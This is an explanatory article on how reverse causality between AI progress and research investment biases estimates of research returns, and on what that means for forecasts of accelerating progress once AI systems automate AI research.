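# Reverse causality between AI progress and research investment

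## What an estimate of research returns measures, and why the direction of cause matters

Reverse causality is the error of treating one thing as the cause of another when the influence runs at least partly the other way. Economists and forecasters risk this error when they estimate how much AI progress a given amount of research produces. They look at how research effort and progress moved together in the past and treat the relation as the effect of effort. But when AI systems visibly improve, investors and companies also put more money, staff and chips into improving them further, so the historical record mixes the two effects. The resulting estimates are used to forecast whether progress would speed up or fade once AI systems do AI research themselves.

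Effort and results have both grown several-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for both. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computation needed to train a language model to a given standard has been falling by about two-thirds a year. Other measures of results have grown faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task would take a skilled human if the best models can complete it in half of their attempts. In the METR figures that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, that length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year.

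These figures are consistent with two explanations. Researchers and chips may have produced the progress, or a few good ideas may have produced it and the results then attracted investors, whose money paid for the researchers and chips. The second explanation is plausible. Projections from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, implied about $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025 on $4.5 billion of revenue, and Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, attributes about $4.1 billion of the spending to computing for research and development. A company that spends so much more than it earns depends on outside investors, who base their decisions on how good they expect its models to become.

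### The law of motion

Most estimates of research returns rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In words and symbols it reads:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute (computing work) needed to reach a fixed level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold. Research input, I, is the effort put into research in a period, including researchers, compute for experiments, and AI systems doing research work. The constant θ sets the general level of productivity and does not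 affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

The exponent λ, the effect of current effort, is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when research input rises by 1% and A stays the same. If λ is 0.5, doubling research input raises the pace by about 41%. Values below 1 are plausible because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, rising difficulty, is the percentage fall in the pace when A rises by 1% and research input stays the same. If β is 1, doubling A halves the rate of further percentage gains. The usual explanation is that researchers can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easy ones early. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data.

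The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate. With an r of 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

### Why the line falls at 1

While humans do the research, r affects how fast A grows, and a steady supply of additional researchers can keep growth going at any positive r. Automation changes this, because A then helps to determine its own research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the argument for a fixed stock of chips on which AI systems do all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the systems lets the same chips do twice as much research work, so research input is proportional to A:

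I = c · A

Here c stands for the stock of chips. Putting this into the law of motion gives:

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Since r is λ divided by β, the dividing line is r = 1. To keep the growth rate from falling, each doubling of cumulative research effort must yield at least one doubling of efficiency.

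The derivation rests on several assumptions. Epoch AI points out that it treats thinking as the only input to progress, whereas experiments probably matter a lot too, and better software may not greatly reduce the resources those experiments need. The step I = c · A best fits inference efficiency, which determines how many copies of a trained model a given stock of chips can run. Existing estimates for AI mostly concern training efficiency, where gains produce more capable systems rather than more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, keep the proportionality in that case only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in line with capability, which they call potentially questionable. They also note that r must eventually drop below 1, when software runs into computational and physical limits. A value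 above 1 therefore implies acceleration for as long as it lasts, and nobody knows how long that would be.

### What the data give and what the forecast needs

Analysts estimate these quantities in two main ways. Some take logarithms of the law of motion and regress the pace of progress on research input and A, so the coefficients estimate λ and −β. Others make a growth-ratio estimate, dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input to get r, which is valid if both have been growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues do this with rounded figures. A triples each year and research input roughly triples, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

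Both methods start from a record of what happened, but the forecast depends on how much the pace of progress would change if somebody changed research input and nothing else. A number that measures such an effect is called a causal parameter, and λ in the law of motion is meant to be one. If every leading lab tossed a coin each January and, on heads, doubled its researchers and experimental compute whatever its prospects, then comparing the pace of progress in heads years and tails years at the same level of A would give λ. Real labs instead expand when the work is going well or looks about to, so their big-budget years differ from their small-budget years in more than the budget.

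Suppose, as an extreme case, that progress in a field came entirely from luck, so that the true λ was zero, and that funders doubled the field's budget in every lucky year. The record would show fast progress in the big-budget years and slow progress in the rest, so a regression on it would give a clearly positive λ. The correlation would be real, but a government could not speed up the field by doubling its budget.

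Forecasts of automated research are particularly sensitive to this confusion because forecasters already build in feedback from progress to effort, through the step I = c · A above. They need historical data only to estimate the effect of effort on progress. If the historical λ also includes some of the past feedback through investors and hiring managers, the forecast in effect counts feedback twice.

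Erdil and colleagues' best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measure effort by the number of tests that its developers' shared platform completes each day, and find that effort has a statistically significant influence on the pace of improvement. But they acknowledge that effort may depend on how promising the work seems at the time, which could bias their estimate in either direction and might even overturn the finding. They looked for an instrument, something that changes effort and affects progress only through effort, but found none they trusted.

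Research returns are hard to estimate when research input and productivity rise together, even if progress has no effect on investment. In the US productivity data that Erdil and colleagues reanalyse, the two have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three uncorrelated ones would. More varied data would reduce this problem, but a longer record would not correct for reverse causality. If budgets respond to progress, more years of such data only make the biased estimate more precise.

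### Reverse causality, common causes and bad measurement

Reverse causality in AI could arise when a lab tries a new training method that works far better than anyone had reason to expect. The lab's models improve within months, investors notice, and within the year the lab has raised money, hired staff and ordered chips. In yearly data, progress and effort jump at the same time, though the progress came first and caused the increase in effort. A change in the pace of progress that measured effort doesn't explain, such as the improvement from this method, is called a progress shock. When effort responds to such shocks, the resulting error in a regression is called simultaneity bias.

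Effort and progress can also rise together because something else raises both. In AI, the obvious candidate is compute. As chips become more plentiful, labs have reason to hire people to use them, and algorithms that work well only at large scale become useful. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. An analyst who leaves out compute will credit researchers with gains that depended on the chips, and Chan and colleagues expect this to make published values of r too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worry about a common cause that is harder to observe. They ask whether AI companies use more compute per employee when staff become relatively expensive. A general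 rise in researchers' productivity could raise the wages of specialised staff and also let each of them use more compute, even if companies were not substituting compute for staff.

Measurement error can bias an estimate of r whichever way cause runs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the number of different authors who published papers in a field as a proxy for research labour. The estimate then depends heavily on where the analyst draws the field's boundary. A narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also drives progress, and in a young field it can grow much faster than a broad count because it starts from a lower base. Faster measured growth in effort lowers the growth-ratio estimate of r, even if the real amount of research is the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff numbers are also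 flawed, because a company's headcount includes many people who do no research.

These faults often occur together, but they need different remedies. Complete records of who worked on what would greatly reduce measurement error. Adding a good data series for compute to the regression, alongside research labour, would account for much of the common cause that Chan and colleagues describe. Neither would remove reverse causality, since even complete data on researchers' hours and chips' workloads would not show how much of the effort was there because the research was already succeeding.

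### How much error the forecast can bear

A moderate bias in r matters because published values are much closer to the threshold of 1 than, say, 5 or 0.2, where it would hardly matter. The central estimates that Tadepalli compares lie between 0.8 and 4, with most of those given as a single number between 0.8 and 2. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07.

Chan and colleagues calculate what a value moderately above 1 would imply after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research, they get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its original pace after roughly a year and a half. If reverse causality has inflated λ by a few tenths and left β alone, most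 or all of this acceleration could disappear.

| True λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | about 17 months |
| 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.19 | about 33 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | never; the pace slowly declines |

Correcting an overestimate of 0.2 nearly doubles the wait, and correcting one of 0.4 removes the acceleration altogether. Correcting an underestimate would turn a forecast of fading progress into one of runaway growth.

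The estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, but these mostly reflect sources of error other than reverse causality. Tadepalli's 95% interval for r, 0.45 to 2.52, comes from varying the measured growth rates of efficiency and research labour over the ranges the evidence allows, then dividing one by the other. The calculation doesn't include how strongly research labour responds to progress.

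## How progress raises hiring, funding and compute spending

The investment response is the change in research input that progress causes. Its size depends on whether people respond to the level of A or to the pace of progress. A customer pays for what a model can do today, so revenue follows the level of A. An investor who buys shares in a loss-making lab cares more about how fast its models are improving. The response to the level, η (eta), is the percentage rise in research input when A rises by 1%. The response to the pace, κ (kappa), is the percentage rise in research input when the pace of progress rises by 1%. Both reflect the decisions of many people, including customers, lenders, students and research managers, some of whom act within days while others take years.

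### Revenue from better models

A company that releases a better model can sell more of it and spend part of the extra revenue on research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. One explanation You and Bye offer for the latest surge is that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

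Compute spending has grown at a similar rate. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Staff numbers have grown more slowly than revenue, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that both labs now earn more per employee than any other large listed technology company.

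| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | about $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| Growth in compute spending | 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Revenue per employee, May 2026 | about $14 million | about $6.5 million |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

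A company can turn higher sales into more compute within a quarter if it is willing to pay a higher price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, while its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The company blamed the resulting operating loss mainly on short-term compute contracts, which cost it far more than multi-year ones. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, but turning that spending into working chips will take years.

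Research input probably responds less to progress than these totals suggest. Some of the compute serves customers, and some of the extra money pays for higher prices, because labs that have all had a good year bid for the same chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate growth in research input by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of research spending. They add that no existing price index suits AI research, in which compute rapidly gets cheaper but wages do not.

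Revenue also lags behind progress. You and Bye expect that sales would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing models. A lab's budget this year therefore depends partly on advances that it or its rivals made a year or more ago.

### Investors who pay before the revenue arrives

Investors can act earlier than customers, on any news that changes how much they expect future models to earn. These investors are shareholders, lenders, suppliers and sometimes governments.

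For example, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which investors assembled in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips and the rest for buildings. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying.

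The interest rates give a rough price for the risk. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that had no guarantee. The 2.75-percentage-point gap overstates the guarantee's value because the unguaranteed debt is also repaid last. Lenders were still willing to lend the $4.5 billion against the chips and payments from a company with a short history of earning money.

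Lenders made these decisions within months, but the chips arrive later. They release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Chips that start running in 2027 will reflect what investors believed in early 2026. If those beliefs prove right, yearly data will show effort rising first and progress following. An analyst who checks only which rose first would conclude that effort caused all the progress, although expected progress had caused some of the effort.

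The largest cloud companies also appear to plan well ahead. Their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and is on course for $770 billion in 2026. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. A trend line would be unlikely to come so close if they revised their budgets after every new model. Epoch AI also estimated that five of them were on track to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Further growth depends more on reserves and outside lenders, whose expectations can change faster than construction plans.

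The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-known case of a visible success that brought in money. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in the company, which news reports put at $10 billion, and during that year OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $1 billion. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, a version of GPT-3.5, months before the release, but ChatGPT let millions of people see for themselves what such a model could do. Investors respond to visible progress, which may come well after the gain in algorithmic efficiency that made it possible.

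Disappointing progress has reduced investment. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI it had commissioned from the mathematician James Lighthill, who judged that the field had fallen far short of its promises. A central reason was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows beyond the reach of any computer as problems become more realistic. The council cut its support, and AI research continued on a serious scale at only a few British universities. Large sums returned ten years later with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million scheme for computing research that included AI. The government started it largely out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, so the recovery owed little to progress in Britain.

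### Researchers and students

People also choose their field partly by its prospects. A breakthrough makes AI look more interesting and better paid, which can draw people into the field. An engineer can change employers in a few months, but a student who started a doctorate in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT will typically finish around 2028 or 2029. Doctoral students do contribute research before they graduate.

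There is much less evidence for this response than for the response of money. Staff at the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year, which is consistent with it, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024 fall in the same range. But headcounts include only the people a lab hired, so they would look the same if no more people wanted to work on AI than before and the labs had outbid other employers. They also overstate the growth of the field's research input when one lab hires from another, since a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI increases OpenAI's staff without increasing the field's total.

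### Cheaper AI and total compute spending

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, people argued publicly about whether better algorithms lead to more or less spending on compute. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute used for comparable models. Many commentators concluded that labs would need fewer chips, while Epoch AI argued that labs would spend more on compute.

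Whether cheaper AI raises total spending on it depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of a unit of AI work halves and customers buy 1.5 times as much, total spending falls by a quarter. If they buy three times as much, it rises by half. Some executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a fuel more efficiently can raise the total amount burned. Epoch AI rejects this reasoning because most modern studies find that efficiency gains reduce energy use overall. It asks instead how easily AI can replace other things people and firms buy. If AI replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), a fall in its price raises its share of all spending.

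Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect progress to raise compute spending. First, better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile because the same compute yields a more capable model. Epoch AI calls this the performance effect and expects DeepSeek's main innovations to have it, since they should still help at scales larger than any yet tried. Second, cheaper AI attracts work that people or other software used to do, which raises spending on running the models. The performance effect bears directly on research, while running models for customers funds research only if the lab reinvests the income.

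The evidence for the argument is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era, while algorithms were improving rapidly. Epoch AI treats this as directly contradicting the view that efficiency reduces spending, but it shows only that any such reduction was too small to outweigh everything else that affected spending. Because spending and efficiency rose together, it is hard to isolate the effect of one on the other, and research returns are hard to estimate for the same reason. Spending may have risen because bigger models worked better, chips improved or investors became excited, and it might have risen even faster if algorithms had stagnated.

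Evidence from 2026 is more specific but has a similar weakness. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models so much more. The new versions were also better, so it is unclear how much of the extra use came from the lower price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, with compute costs falling and use growing faster. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that demand for models was growing faster than capacity. Under those conditions, chips freed by running a model more efficiently are unlikely to sit idle, because waiting customers quickly take them up.

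The strongest objection comes from the history of computing. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing rose from a negligible share of US economic output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but then fell to about 0.6% by early 2025, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the decline to saturation, since few people who own a good phone have much use for a second. If AI follows the same course, everyone will eventually have as many good answers as they want, and halving the compute used for each answer will mostly reduce the number of chips in use.

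Epoch AI replies that AI differs from earlier computing because it may replace workers across most of the economy. Wages make up about 60% of US output, so if compute spending reached that size, its share of output would rise a hundredfold. This forecast doesn't show how spending has responded so far. Saturation is not yet a serious concern for the data analysts use now, because the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. It matters more when projecting today's investment response decades ahead, because η could shrink or turn negative as markets saturate.

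### AI systems as research labour

Researchers can use a better model for AI research as soon as they have access to it. They choose how much work to delegate to it, and managers decide how many chips to set aside. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model family launched in July, reports that the share of research compute used to run AI models that write code for the company's own staff grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so the multiple partly reflects a small base. Over the same period, internal agents' use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rose about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that such figures measure adoption and do not by themselves measure research progress.

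The growth continued after the launch. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that this spending was doubling roughly every month. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

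Research investment responds to progress fastest when a lab's own staff start using a new model. While OpenAI's staff were testing GPT‑5.6 before its release, daily output tokens per active researcher averaged more than twice the highest level seen with GPT‑5.5. Spending per researcher then rose steeply from late July. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT‑6 Astra. If so, a gain in capability raised research input within weeks, before any customer or investor could respond to it.

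According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

These numbers overstate the addition to total research input, because chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time. In the short run, a lab mostly moves compute between uses, and can do so quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers shifted other projects onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall.

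An hour of an agent's running time is worth an unknown fraction of an hour of a researcher's time, but agents clearly add some research labour that staff counts miss, which distorts growth-ratio estimates. Data that end in 2024 are largely free of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues judge that compute for AI research agents was probably a small part of research input until coding agents became widely used.

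### More effort because progress has slowed

Slow progress can also raise research input. If a lab has promised a result by a certain date and falls behind, its managers may add people and compute to catch up. They can reassign existing staff and chips within weeks, but hiring takes longer. In this case κ is negative, because slower progress leads to more research input.

Labs set such targets. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, a goal it says it has met. It also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets don't show that OpenAI raised its effort when work was going badly. Meta comes closer to an example. Developers gave its Llama 4 models a cool reception in April 2025. That June, Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr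 Wang, to lead a new AI group.

Llama 4 disappointed largely because rival models had improved so much, so Meta was also responding to fast progress elsewhere. Meta's own figures would show effort rising after a failure, while industry totals would show effort rising with progress.

Long records from other fields don't establish the same behaviour, although they are sometimes read as evidence of it. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. This shows that discoveries became harder to make, but not why firms paid for the extra researchers. A chipmaker might have hired them to keep up with a planned schedule, or because growing sales let it afford them. The first motive would make κ negative and the second would make η positive, so workforce growth alone isn't enough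 to establish either.

### The missing estimate

Direct evidence shows several ways in which progress raises research effort, but nobody has a credible estimate of the total response. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the measurements that research on AI progress lacks. They want to know how much a given improvement in capability adds to a lab's budget, through revenue or fundraising. Existing data are not enough to estimate this, because outsiders see revenue only at long intervals and much of the spending is funded on expectations of future returns. They ask for credible estimates of how labs' financing costs, for both debt and shares, respond to changes in capability.

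A lab's financing costs reflect what investors expect of it. If a strong new model lets a lab borrow at 7% instead of 8.5%, the same yearly interest bill supports about a fifth more debt, and the lab can order more chips before it has sold anything. The 8.5% on Anthropic's unguaranteed debt is a rate from a single date, so it can't show how financing costs respond to progress. Measuring that response would require the rate, or the lab's share price, just before and just after unexpected news about its models.

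Without such an estimate, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume a value in the version of their model that includes these economic feedbacks. They assume investment in compute and data rises one-for-one with economic output, or with a single firm's revenue. They leave the feedbacks out of their numerical calibration for simplicity and because they expect the larger ones to be slow.

Dividing the growth rate of compute spending by the growth rate of A gives η only if better algorithms caused all the growth in spending and spending is a fair measure of research input. With A tripling each year, fourfold growth in compute spending would give Anthropic an η of ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26, and threefold growth would give OpenAI an η of 1. Customers' adoption of older models and improvements in chips probably also raised spending, which would make both figures too high.

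## How the investment response distorts regressions

Nobody knows how strongly research input responds to progress, but for any assumed response two equations give the direction of the error and its size. The simplest case compares periods with the same algorithmic efficiency, so that A drops out of the law of motion. Let y be the logarithm of the pace of progress and x the logarithm of research input, both measured as deviations from their averages. Then:

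y = λx + u

x = κy + v

The first equation is the law of motion with the progress shock u added. The second is the investment response, where κ is its strength. The last term, v, is variation in effort from outside causes, such as a change in interest rates or a fire at a chip factory. We assume these causes are unrelated to the progress shock.

Each equation contains the other's left-hand side, so they have to be solved together. Substituting the first into the second gives:

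x = (v + κu) / (1 − κλ)

y = (λv + u) / (1 − κλ)

The denominator reflects the loop in which effort speeds progress and faster progress attracts more effort. The loop settles only if κλ is below 1, which holds in all the examples here. Least squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line to scattered points, gives a correct λ only if effort is unrelated to the shock. Here they are related, because the solution for effort, x, includes the term κu.

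### The sign and size of the error

The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The loop's denominator cancels, and with enough data the slope converges to:

(λσv² + κσu²) / (σv² + κ²σu²)

Here σv² is the variance of the outside variation in effort, and σu² is the variance of the progress shocks. The term λσv² reflects the true effect, since it comes from outside changes in effort that then changed progress. The term κσu² comes from investors responding to progress shocks. The denominator is the total variation in effort from both sources.

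The same expression is a weighted average of λ and 1/κ, with weights proportional to σv² and κ²σu². If effort responded only to progress, σv² would be zero and the regression would return exactly 1/κ, the reciprocal of the coefficient in the investors' rule, even if research had no effect.

Suppose the true λ is 0.5. The estimates for a positive and a negative response are then:

| Outside variation in effort | κ = 0.5 (funding follows success) | κ = −0.5 (effort makes up for slow progress) |
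|---|---|---|
| Same variance as the shocks | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Four times the variance of the shocks | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The regression overstates the effect of effort when customers and investors reward fast progress, and understates it when managers add people to a project that has fallen behind. In the top right cell, the understatement is so large that the estimated effect is zero, even though doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by 41%.

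A small amount of contamination is enough to distort the estimate. In the top left cell, outside causes account for 80% of the variation in effort, and the estimate is still 60% too high. With four times as much outside variation, they account for 94%, and the estimate is about 18% too high. If β were 0.6 and the analyst knew it exactly, the 60% error would raise the estimate of r from 0.83 to 1.33, making fading progress look like accelerating progress.

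A stronger response can make the error smaller. With equal variances, raising κ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.75, because a stronger response also increases the variance of effort, which is the estimate's denominator. So an analyst who learned that AI investment had become more sensitive to progress would know the sign of the error but would need figures for the two variances to tell whether it had grown.

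The two responses can also occur together. If investors add 0.5% to the industry's effort for each 1% of extra pace while managers cut 0.3% because they are ahead of schedule, κ for the industry is 0.2. Evidence from sales and fundraising suggests that the positive response is larger for AI as a whole, though a single lab may behave differently.

### The same problem in studies of firms

The problem is much older than research on AI. In the 1920s the economist Paul Douglas began to estimate how much output depends on labour and capital by regressing output on both. Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, objected that firms choose their labour and capital partly according to how productive they are. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013) restate the objection in *R&D and Productivity*. A firm expands when its productivity rises and contracts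 when it falls, so inputs are correlated with a productivity term that the analyst can't observe.

Economic theory suggests a value of κ for such a firm. In *Estimating Production Functions*, Schrimpf (2025) derives how much labour a firm hires if it takes prices and wages as given and maximises expected profit. If λ now stands for the effect of labour on output, a 1% rise in expected productivity raises hiring by 1/(1 − λ) per cent. With λ at 0.5, the firm hires 2% more people and its output also rises by 2%, half from the productivity gain and half from the extra staff. Labour and output therefore move in proportion, so κ is 1.

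If all firms faced the same prices, there would be no outside variation, and a regression of output on labour would give 1/κ, or 1, whatever the true λ. Griliches (1998), in *R&D and Productivity*, points out that firms with the same technology and costs have no clear reason to choose different research budgets, and that if their budgets were identical there would be nothing to estimate. If the budgets do differ, the analyst has to know why.

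An AI lab would also have a κ of 1 if it valued a year's progress in proportion to the rate of progress and spent on research until the last dollar returned exactly a dollar of value. In practice, 1 is more a reference point than a measurement, because labs can't always raise the money or find the chips, and they often spend in the hope of distant returns.

The bias also depends on how quickly people can adjust each input. Ackerberg's *Lecture Notes* (2017) split the unexplained part of output into a component that the firm can predict when it chooses its inputs and one that it can't. A farmer, for example, can predict the usual weather but not this year's departure from it. Only the predictable component biases the regression. A firm that must order machines a year ahead knows less about the coming year than it will when it hires staff, so Ackerberg expects more bias in the labour coefficient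 than in the capital coefficient. By the same argument, the running time of AI research agents is a riskier measure of effort than chips ordered long before, because staff can change the running time from one day to the next. The advantage of chips shrinks if the buyers foresaw the progress when they ordered.

Economists have tried to remove the predictable component by comparing each firm only with itself at other times. This works if a firm's hidden advantage never changes, which Ackerberg calls a strong assumption. In Griliches's panel of 214 US manufacturers between 1973 and 1988, this method cut the estimated effect of physical capital from 0.46 to 0.18 but raised that of research capital from 0.034 to 0.099. If permanently better firms had simply done more research, one would expect the research figure to fall. Correcting for a hidden advantage can therefore raise or lower an estimate,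 especially because comparisons within firms also magnify errors in the data.

Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, reviewed half a century of attempts to estimate how inputs affect output. They concluded that researchers had escaped simultaneity only by using thinner and thinner slices of data, which made other problems worse. For AI the slices would be very thin, because there are only a handful of leading labs with a few years of records each. Comparing a lab with itself over time also would not remove the effect of a shock such as a new training method, which arrives in a particular year and benefits the lab from then on.

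Another approach avoids regression by inferring an input's effect on output from how much firms spend on it. If a firm minimises its costs in competitive markets, the share of revenue it spends on an input equals that effect. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) apply this to AI in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. US research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, so Douglas and Verstyuk set the effect of labour at 0.8 and that of computing at 0.2. They find that the result fits decades of papers, patents and benchmark scores reasonably well.

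Using cost shares avoids simultaneity bias but can't estimate λ. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that the two effects add up to 1, so the cost shares only show how that total is split. The method also assumes that firms balance costs against current output, which poorly describes labs that borrow against revenue they hope to earn years later.

### When A changes as well

Real data rarely hold A fixed, so the usual regression includes it. With a for the logarithm of A, the equation becomes:

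y = λx − βa + u

Progress shocks in AI probably last more than one period, which would bias a regression that includes A. If each shock lasted only one period, including A would do little harm in a long record, because the level of A at the start of a year would reflect earlier shocks, which would be unrelated to the new one. But suppose a promising line of research opens up in one year and keeps producing advances for the next four. By the third year, A is higher than measured effort alone would have made it, and progress is still fast because the line isn't exhausted. High A and fast progress occur in the same years, and the regression omits the cause, so it underestimates how much a high A slows research. The estimate of β is therefore too low, which makes r too high.

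That is the tendency when the shock is related to A and unrelated to effort. If effort responds to the shock too, the two errors interact, and the interaction can be violent when A and effort have grown together. To see this, rescale each series so that its standard deviation is 1, with the shock measured on the same scale as the pace of progress. Let ρ be the correlation between log A and log I, p the covariance of effort with the shock, and q the covariance of A with the shock. Least squares then makes these errors:

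error in λ = (p − ρq) / (1 − ρ²)

error in β = (ρp − q) / (1 − ρ²)

The denominator is the share of the variation in effort that A doesn't account for. A regression with both variables can estimate λ only from that unexplained variation. Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and research, which makes the denominator 5.1%. Dividing by it multiplies p − ρq and ρp − q by nearly 20.

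| Covariance of effort with the shock (p) | Covariance of A with the shock (q) | Error in λ | Error in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.97 | +0.95 |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

If shocks account for most of the variation in the pace of progress, a covariance of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 or 0.06, which is too weak to see in a scatter plot. With effort as the only regressor, it would shift the standardised λ by 0.05. In the first row, it shifts λ by 0.97 and raises β by almost as much, although A is unrelated to the shock. The regression overestimates the effect of effort, and because A rises whenever effort does, a larger β is needed to bring the predicted pace back down to the actual pace.

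In the third row, effort and A covary equally with the shock, and the errors almost vanish. The estimates therefore depend on a difference of a few hundredths between two covariances that nobody can observe. Persistent shocks lower the estimate of β only if q is larger than ρp. If investors respond strongly enough, the estimate is too high even when shocks persist.

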